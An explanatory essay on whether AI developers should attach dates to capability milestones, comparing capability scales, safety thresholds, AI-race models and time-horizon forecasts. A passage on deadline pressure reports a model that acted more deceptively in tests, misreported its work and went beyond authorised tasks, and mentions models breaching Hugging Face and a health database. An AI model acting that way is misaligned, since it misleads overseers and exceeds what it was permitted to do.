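# Should AI Developers Attach Dates to Capability Milestones?

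## What are capability levels, and which of them carry dates?

A capability level is one step on an AI developer's ordered scale of what its systems can do. Several developers keep such scales, some for the public and some for their own planning, and most of the scales don't include dates. In July 2024, OpenAI presented the best-known scale to its staff, with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, OpenAI's leaders told employees that their systems were at the first level and "on the cusp" of the second. Neither Axios nor Fortune reported dates for the remaining three.

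Readers can learn from an undated scale what the developer expects to come next. If the scale also had reliable dates, a government department or a security team could learn how long it has to prepare. But a date can't be more precise than the event it refers to, so its usefulness depends heavily on what these companies mean by a level.

### How the scales define a step

Most of the scales lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition. Loosely, it means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine existing definitions and replaces the single threshold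 with a grid.

One side of the grid is performance, which is how a system compares on a given task with adults who already have the relevant skill. For English writing, for instance, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The other side is generality, which is the range of tasks the system handles at that standard. To earn a level as a general system, an AI has to reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a narrow system at Level 4 and places the general systems of around 2024 no higher than Level 1.

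OpenAI's levels describe kinds of work rather than degrees of skill, and each is defined by little more than a phrase. The second has a somewhat fuller definition. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes it as basic problem-solving at the level of a person with a doctorate and no access to tools.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, splits AI research and development (R&D) into more than sixty tasks and rates each on a scale from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adopted Epoch AI's ratings in September 2026 for its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs.

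| Level | Google DeepMind: skill compared with people | OpenAI: kind of work | Epoch AI and Anthropic: automation of a research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI, such as a calculator | (no such level) | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Emerging: level with an unskilled person or slightly better | Chatbots: conversation | Marginal: an occasional convenience |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | Assists: speeds up parts of the task |
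| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Agents: taking actions | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile | Innovators: help with invention | Leads: does most of the task while a person supervises |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Organizations: the work of an organization | Autonomous: little or no human involvement |

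The same level number means different things in different columns. Google DeepMind's Level 4 is performance in the top one percent of skilled adults, OpenAI's is helping with an invention, and Anthropic's is doing a piece of research under supervision.

The scales also differ in how easy it is to tell when a level has been reached. Google DeepMind defines its levels by percentiles, but Morris and colleagues concede that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of benchmark tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, finds that the step from percentiles to levels is still underspecified. It also finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, both of which Google DeepMind still controls. The accuracy of any date forecast for Level 3 would therefore depend partly on how Google DeepMind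 later words the test.

Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may mean events two levels apart on the grid. Morris and colleagues think their Level 2 probably best fits many existing definitions of AGI, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4. They also count a system as AGI once it has demonstrated the ability, even if nobody has deployed it. OpenAI's definition emphasizes economic value, which a system may not produce until companies adopt it, so the same system could meet Morris and colleagues' standard some years before it meets OpenAI's.

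OpenAI's own five levels are unclear to begin with. Goldman pointed out that the list doesn't mention AGI, which might be Level 5, Level 4, or a Level 6 that OpenAI had not mentioned. Axios suspected that the companies were replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI. Some critics also doubt that the five levels come in a fixed order.

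Google DeepMind has since tried to supply some of the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a sample of people the same unpublished tasks in each faculty, under the same conditions, and then plot where the system falls among the people. The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework uses a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating half of the second group is presumably easier for most specialist skills, so a system above the median in the new framework need not be "Competent" in the old one. The paper adds that good tests are scarce for metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), attention, learning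 and social cognition. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses shows how far a system is from human performance, but not how long it will take to get there.

The automation scale is the only one of the three with a figure tracked over time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at Level 3 or above. None of it had reached Level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Level 5 requires a system to find a problem, decide what needs doing, build and test a solution, and put it into service without a person.

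Forecasters could extend the trend in such figures to estimate a year. Epoch AI hoped an improved version of its ratings would allow roughly this. But its staff call the current ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic worked out its percentages from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators will monitor the numbers from inside the company, and that the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down. The same caveat would apply to any date estimated from the trend.

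### Thresholds in the safety policies

The companies' safety policies contain another kind of step, the risk threshold, which is a capability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Its definition starts from the harm that someone could do with the model, or that the model could do by itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds. A model counts as High if it could widen existing routes to severe harm and as Critical if it could open new ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works. Staff first work out how an attacker might cause severe harm with an AI system and which capabilities the system would need. They then set a threshold for each capability and tie it to a score on a suite of test tasks. A model that scores below the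 threshold needs no special mitigation for that risk. If a model scores above it, the company adds security against theft of the model and restricts its use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, is accompanied by a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic describes three stages. In the first, which its most powerful models have already reached, models can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic runs these models under protections it calls ASL-3. In the second stage, models could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the third, automated R&D, systems could do the work of large, first-rate research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

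A threshold of this kind is easier to act on than "innovators" because the policy specifies what must happen when a model crosses it, even if the threshold has no date.

### Five things a developer may say about time

Developers do talk about time, in ways that commit them to very different things.

The firmest kind of date is a target, by which a developer aims to reach a milestone. A milestone is any defined capability whose arrival the developer could announce, whether or not it is on a scale. OpenAI has set two targets for AI that does AI research: a system at the standard of a research intern by September 2026, which the company says it has reached, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. A target shows what the developer intends, but not how likely it thinks success is. OpenAI could have set the same 2028 target whether it privately gave itself a 70 percent or a 20 percent chance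 of meeting it.

A forecast is an estimate of when a milestone is likely to arrive, whatever anyone intends. Shah and colleagues are "highly uncertain" about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. Their paper concentrates on Level 4 of the Google DeepMind scale, so this comes close to dating that level, although the sentence containing the year refers only to "powerful AI systems". Anthropic similarly considers the automated R&D described above "plausible, as soon as early 2027".

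Both statements are weak forecasts. "Plausible" could mean a probability of 15 percent or 60 percent. Anthropic's wording gives only the early end of a range, so if 2027 passed without automated R&D, that would not prove the company wrong. A planner can still learn from the statements that these two developers would not rule the dates out.

An if-then commitment ties a protective measure to a capability rather than a date. In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic commits to two measures if it determines that its models could significantly help the expert-backed teams. It will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and it will send policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early.

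Developers still have to estimate when a model will reach a capability threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Shah and colleagues write that developers can prepare mitigations "on appropriate timescales based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". A policy that contains no dates may therefore depend on a forecast that the company does not publish.

A developer may also say only that a level is near, for example that it is "on the cusp" of reaching it. An employee who heard that phrase in July 2024 could reasonably have taken it to mean a few weeks or most of a year. Such remarks carry little risk for a developer because there is no particular day on which they become false.

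A developer may also give no dates. As far as the press accounts show, OpenAI's leaders gave staff no timing for agents, innovators or organizations. Morris and colleagues put no years on their levels either. They warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level particularly fast. If so, the time between two early levels is a poor guide to the time between later ones.

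### Which developers give dates

Dates appear more often in the public statements of AI company leaders than in the capability scales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote its levels paper, said in 2023 that he saw an even chance of AGI by 2028. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted in April 2024 that AI would surpass the smartest human, probably within the following year or within two. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote more vaguely in July 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "in sight".

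Unlike the other three developers, Meta and xAI have no well-known scale of general capability levels. Both published safety frameworks with risk thresholds in 2025.

| Developer | Scale | Dates on the scale? | Dates elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five levels (2024); High and Critical risk thresholds | No; "on the cusp" of Level 2 in July 2024 | Yes: targets for September 2026 and March 2028 |
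| Anthropic | Automation levels 0 to 5 for its own R&D; risk thresholds | None on the automation levels; "as soon as early 2027" for automated R&D | Yes: Amodei, powerful AI as early as 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Levels of AGI, 0 to 5; risk thresholds | No | Yes: "plausible" by 2030 in Shah and colleagues; Legg, even odds by 2028 |
| Meta | Risk thresholds | No | Zuckerberg, "in sight", without a year |
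| xAI | Risk thresholds | No | Yes: Musk, probably 2025, or within two years of April 2024 |

The entries in the last column are hard to match to those in the second. Amodei gave a date for "powerful AI", Legg for AGI and Musk for a machine smarter than any person, and none of these is a numbered level on a company's scale. OpenAI's targets are just as hard to place on its own scale. An automated researcher takes actions, helps with invention and perhaps does the work of a small organization, so different readers could place it at Level 3, 4 or 5.

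### Deadlines for safety work

Anthropic is readier to put dates on its safety work than on its capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, in the version of 19 October 2026, lists five goals with a day attached:

- a policy proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, by 15 December 2026
- automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models, by 1 January 2027
- central records of all critical AI development work, with AI checking them for signs of sabotage or theft, also by 1 January 2027
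- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027
- a broad hardening of the company's security, by 1 July 2027

Anthropic says the dates serve as a "forcing function" that makes many departments work together on tasks none could finish alone. The dates are targets for things largely within the company's control, so setting them is easier than forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

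Outsiders can also roughly track what happened to these goals. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of them, one of which was to launch two ambitious security research projects. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase of those projects from 15 May to 30 September to free people for the general hardening. In October it said it had "broadly" achieved that phase, but acknowledged that physical security controls had received less attention. It finished a goal on testing its own defences ahead of the 1 January 2027 deadline. It retired a goal on keeping Claude in line with its written constitution, having done part of the work less extensively than intended.

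The dates are firmer than the goals they apply to. For the security hardening, Anthropic promises to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list. It can meet the January policy goal by publishing either a framework or an explanation of why it decided against one. It also reserves the right to change any of the goals, though it says it will try not to lower them merely because it failed to meet them.

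Google DeepMind's approach in the Shah paper has no such deadlines. Because powerful systems might come soon, the authors want an "anytime" approach, built from measures the company could quickly add to its current training methods. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow, but they explicitly assume no limit on how fast progress might be in calendar time. A wrong forecast harms such a plan less than it harms a schedule, but the plan gives outsiders fewer dates on which to check whether the company is keeping up.

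Anthropic's roadmap links its dated goals to its forecast in one place, where the company says it expects to have accomplished most of them by the time its systems can automate R&D, which it thinks could be early 2027. The list of goals it expects to have met by that point leaves out the general hardening of security, which has a deadline of 1 July 2027. If the capability arrived in early 2027, it would come before the company had finished this work, its widest security programme.

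Anthropic may already have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, depending on how one reads it. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. In November the blogger thezvi relayed the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. "Dramatic" would be a strong word for the lower end of that range, but neither the roadmap's forecast nor its description of automated R&D specifies how large a speed-up would count.

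## Why do developers leave dates out?

Developers have said little about why their capability scales have no dates. OpenAI has called the timeline uncertain, and Anthropic has argued that details about its progress would help competitors. Outsiders have guessed at other motives, some of them plausible, such as the fear of starting a race or of missing a deadline in public.

### Uncertainty about the timeline

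OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain in its 2018 charter, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they are uncertain too. A developer that can't tell whether a capability level is three years away or fifteen would mislead people by giving it a single year, because readers tend to remember the year and forget the uncertainty.

But this argument against a single year doesn't rule out a range or a set of probabilities. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of reaching a capability level by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2030 could publish both numbers, so readers would know how unsure it was.

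Developers also need such estimates for their own decisions. In the same charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI couldn't apply that rule without estimating a probability and a date. Anthropic also makes forecasts internally. When METR's staff studied the company in 2026, they saw forecasts of how future models would score on various measures, according to the German text of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Those forecasts may look only a few months ahead, and a benchmark score is easier to predict than the arrival of automated research. Still, Anthropic makes numerical forecasts internally despite the uncertainty, so uncertainty can't fully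 explain why the public scale has none.

### Anthropic's redactions

In November 2026, during a dispute about evidence, Anthropic gave its reason for leaving dates out. METR had investigated the company's pace from 12 August to 29 October. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

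METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR explained in posts that appear in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision on the day the report came out. He wrote that revealing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be wrong because the information was commercially sensitive and because revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". By a roadmap he meant methods to copy rather than a list of milestones. If other developers went faster, he argued, the risks that worried METR would get worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder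 to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

His explanation covers the causes of progress. If one new training method accounted for most of the speed-up, a rival that learned this could adopt it within months. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown competitors where extra effort would be wasted.

The explanation doesn't obviously apply to a date given without other details. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of the company's overall pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report also gave the months when three unreleased models finished training, the latest in September and October. A competitor probably learns more from those details than from a statement that Claude might reach Level 5 of the automation scale in 2028.

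A date can sometimes reveal research progress. If Anthropic suddenly moved its estimate for a capability level from 2030 to 2027, competitors would suspect a discovery and might return to ideas they had abandoned. The risk is greater for a narrow milestone, such as automated chip design, than for AGI, because competitors would have a better idea of where to look. Near-term dates are also commercially sensitive, because customers may put off buying and rivals may time their launches accordingly.

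The companies have had trouble drawing this line with outside reviewers. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate, continuing arrangement that Anthropic then made with METR. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

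On those terms, METR could presumably publish a forecast while Anthropic removed the methods behind it. Outsiders would then have a date they couldn't check.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

McCandlish worried about competitors learning how Anthropic makes progress. Some theorists worry more broadly that competitors may cut corners on safety merely because they learn how far along everyone is. This argument for secrecy comes mostly from academic models, not from developers' accounts of their own scales.

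In the best-known version, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

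The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping precautions won't change who wins. If μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

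Armstrong and colleagues work out how safely the teams would behave in three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s × e. But with n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes its AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so every team chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1.

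In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take more risk than strong ones because they probably can't win otherwise.

In the third case, everyone knows everything, and the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is the gap between the two best teams and e is enmity. With enmity at 1, the second team would give up all its precautions to win, so a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can keep a safety level of only 0.3 and still win. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If the advantage were 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

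For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) and importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge raises the danger. When capabilities are public, a close race is enough to make the leader reckless. When they are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which happens less often when capabilities vary widely. The third row is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little.

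Adding teams usually makes things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the first row becomes 67 percent.

The most striking difference in the table is between the first column and the other two. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first column because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers that test every model know somewhat more than that, and leaving dates off a chart doesn't change what they know. They can still choose whether to tell others, but in this model telling others changes the risk much less, and sometimes lowers it.

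### What changes when luck matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a state that leads by k in net performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)). Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory.

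When two equally capable states compete and one gives up half its safety while the other stays completely safe, the less safe state wins about 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 95 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 6. As decisiveness (m) grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. Public knowledge lowers the risk when states learn they are far apart, because they compete less, and raises it when they learn they are close, because they drop their precautions. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and even close rivals gain little by dropping precautions, so the first effect is stronger.

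Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed that it was far behind and quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

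Sputnik had the opposite effect from what they expect of openness between distant rivals. The satellite made a close competitor's progress public, and President Eisenhower then gave the delayed American programme a higher priority. The United States launched a satellite four months later.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since they were chosen with the model in mind. In both models, public information is true and describes what competitors can do now. But a developer's target date is a claim about the future that outsiders usually can't verify, so an inflated date could work more like Khrushchev's boast than like an open exchange of facts.

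The history of the atomic bomb is a better argument for secrecy. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. It greatly increased funding, and spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. If they are right, forecasts may become accurate around the time that publishing them becomes most dangerous.

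AI developers may not have reached that point. Anthropic's "plausible, as soon as early 2027" falls well short of the confidence of 1942. But a company that expects AI to speed up its own improvement might well think a lead of a few months would decide the race. We can't tell from the models which description fits.

How laggards behave is also in some doubt. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a competitor that knows it is far behind to compete less. The main result of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests the opposite, although an idealised experiment may be a poor guide to how companies with boards and regulators behave. If laggards do take more risks, an impressive date from the leader could do harm even in a race where luck matters.

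### What rivals already know, and what a slowdown would require

The usual reply to the race argument, that developers can already judge one another's pace from the models they release, is only partly right. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Data from unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. Even METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Rival developers are probably better informed than most outsiders, but a credible date based on unreleased models could still tell them something new.

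A better reply is that developers can't coordinate a slowdown if they know nothing about one another's pace. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, suggests why this is hard without that knowledge. In the model, the firms share a risk of disaster that depends on how far they push the technology. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't properly observe one another, they end up in a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first.

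Secrecy has a similar drawback in the older model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can make it harder for competitors to build the trust they need to reach agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one possible agreement, in which the laggard promises not to pursue a particular technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them, so both sides would want a fairly good idea of its size.

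However, a slowdown wouldn't require public dates. Developers would mainly need to know how fast the others were moving and whether they had kept their promises. They could share that information through an evaluator without announcing when they expected AGI. The argument is therefore a reason not to keep their pace secret, but only a weak reason to put years on a capability scale.

### Deadline pressure

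Another reason attributed to developers is that a public date can put pressure on the company that sets it to claim success too early. A manager who has publicly promised an automated researcher by March 2028 may be tempted to shorten the tests in February, or to count a system as automated when it still needs regular help. Outsiders have more trouble detecting the second, because the developer usually writes the definition and then announces that it has met it.

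In one recent case, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but shelved the release in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks its testers had authorised, without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to the user.

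OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The article describes the decision as a rare example of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

So a developer can let a date slip when tests go badly. But this was an easier case than a public capability target would be. October was a release date, which OpenAI controlled, and as far as the press accounts show, it was an internal plan rather than a public promise. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and another had accessed an Australian health database. After these incidents, a misbehaving product could easily have harmed the company more than a delay would. OpenAI might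 have decided differently if it had been under less scrutiny and had promised the date publicly.

Leaving dates out doesn't remove deadline pressure, because companies have internal schedules and competitors' launches create unplanned deadlines. Outsiders can't tell when a company is rushing to meet a secret schedule, but if the schedule is public, they can at least ask in the final months whether testing has become shorter. Anthropic's postponed security deadline suggests that a public date can also be moved with little controversy.

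Changing the definition is a more serious problem, because a developer can do it and still appear to be on time. Publishing a fixed test with the date would make this harder.

### The cost of being wrong in public

Missing a date is also embarrassing, because anyone can quote the failed prediction back at the developer. A developer that gave no date avoids this, even if it privately expected the milestone just as early. A dated claim may also create legal risk, particularly for a company that sells shares to the public.

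Fear of embarrassment probably explains why executives like phrases such as "as early as 2026", which name a year but no latest date. This remains an inference, because executives are unlikely to give that fear as their reason.

Missed dates would hurt developers' reputations less if developers gave probabilities. If a developer gave a milestone a 30 percent chance by 2027 and it didn't happen, the forecast would still have been reasonable. Some journalists would call it a failure, but over several forecasts readers could see whether the developer's 30 percent chances came true about three times in ten. A developer can't earn a reputation for accurate forecasts without giving numbers.

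Saying too little can also be embarrassing. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This may have been partly due to timing, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than one Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Even so, Anthropic faced a public finding that its account was too low, though it had missed no deadline.

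### Why developers announce dates anyway

Company leaders name years fairly often, so dates must have benefits too. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists three reasons, drawn from earlier economic work, for a firm in a research race to reveal its progress. The firm may want to signal its strength and commitment, to persuade risk-averse competitors to drop out, or to establish that an invention already exists so that nobody else can patent it.

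The first two could apply to a target date. A small developer that believes OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 might conclude that catching up isn't worth the money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer competitors is usually safer, so the date could make the race safer if enough developers left for this reason. But the Soviet missile boast was also meant to discourage competition, and it provoked a buildup instead.

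Dates may also help developers raise money and recruit staff. An investor can more easily estimate what a data centre is worth if the developer says when the resulting AI will be able to do valuable work. A researcher choosing between employers may prefer the one that expects a breakthrough within two years. These are reasonable guesses, but it would be hard to show that a particular date helped a developer raise a particular sum.

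Anthropic's position in November shows how the motives can overlap. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in what an Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat said could be the largest stock market debut ever. METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled was both a safety warning and good news for prospective shareholders. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the pace but redacted the causes, which informed the public, protected its methods and advertised its progress. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone how much each of these mattered.

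Politicians are another audience, and a threat that might arrive in early 2027 is harder for them to ignore than an undated one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended openness about targets as in the public interest, but others see self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into adopting rules that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that this accusation was convenient for Sacks's side and that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

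Albergotti also quotes Stephen Miran, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who said that anyone claiming to know exactly how AI will turn out is "a hubristic fool". Neither Sacks nor Miran was talking specifically about dates for capability levels, but their complaints apply to such dates, since a near date makes a warning more frightening and an exact date suggests more knowledge than anyone has.

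Emery-Xu and colleagues add that hype can be dangerous as well as misleading. If governments wrongly believe that progress will be fast and certain, they will treat the race as more decisive than it is and take risks they would otherwise avoid. In 2023 the researchers gave the example of media excitement about language models, when the experts they cited still expected human-level AI to be decades away. That example looks weaker now that Anthropic considers automated research plausible by early 2027, a date that may suit the company but could still turn out to be right.

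## How far ahead can a capability milestone be forecast?

Most numerical forecasts of AI milestones extend a trend. The forecaster measures what AI systems can do now, decides how much more the milestone requires, and calculates how long the trend would take to cover the difference. Each step is uncertain. Even for a fairly modest milestone, defensible choices can lead to forecasts ranging from five months to nearly two and a half years.

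### Extending the time horizon

Forecasters rely heavily on the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in 2025 because AI systems soon score close to full marks on an ordinary benchmark, and those scores cannot be compared with results on the harder test that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts can usefully spend eight hours, and rated each task by how long a person needs for it.

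Because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, the calculation is short:

*time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)*

In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 3.4 more doublings from 16 hours. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in about 301 days. With a doubling time of 207 days, close to the seven months METR originally estimated from a longer record, it would take about 700 days.

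This calculation shows how much the result depends on which years the forecaster fits the trend to. It is not a forecast, because METR says values above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was then using.

Either doubling time is defensible. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expected this slowdown because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that succeed. Once this training takes up a large share of the computing budget, developers can't expand it much faster than the budget grows.

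Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the faster trend. It fits several curves to each of four capability measures and checks how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The results don't show how long the faster pace will last, since the gains from one new technique can run out.

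### Where are we now, and how far is there to go?

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The two ends are 2.7 doublings apart, so uncertainty about the model's current capability alone can shift a forecast date by 240 days at the fast doubling time and by more than 550 at the slow one.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the intervals have become so wide. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and it has guessed, rather than measured, how long many of the long ones take humans. The strongest models also complete most of the suite, so the tasks no longer distinguish well between them.

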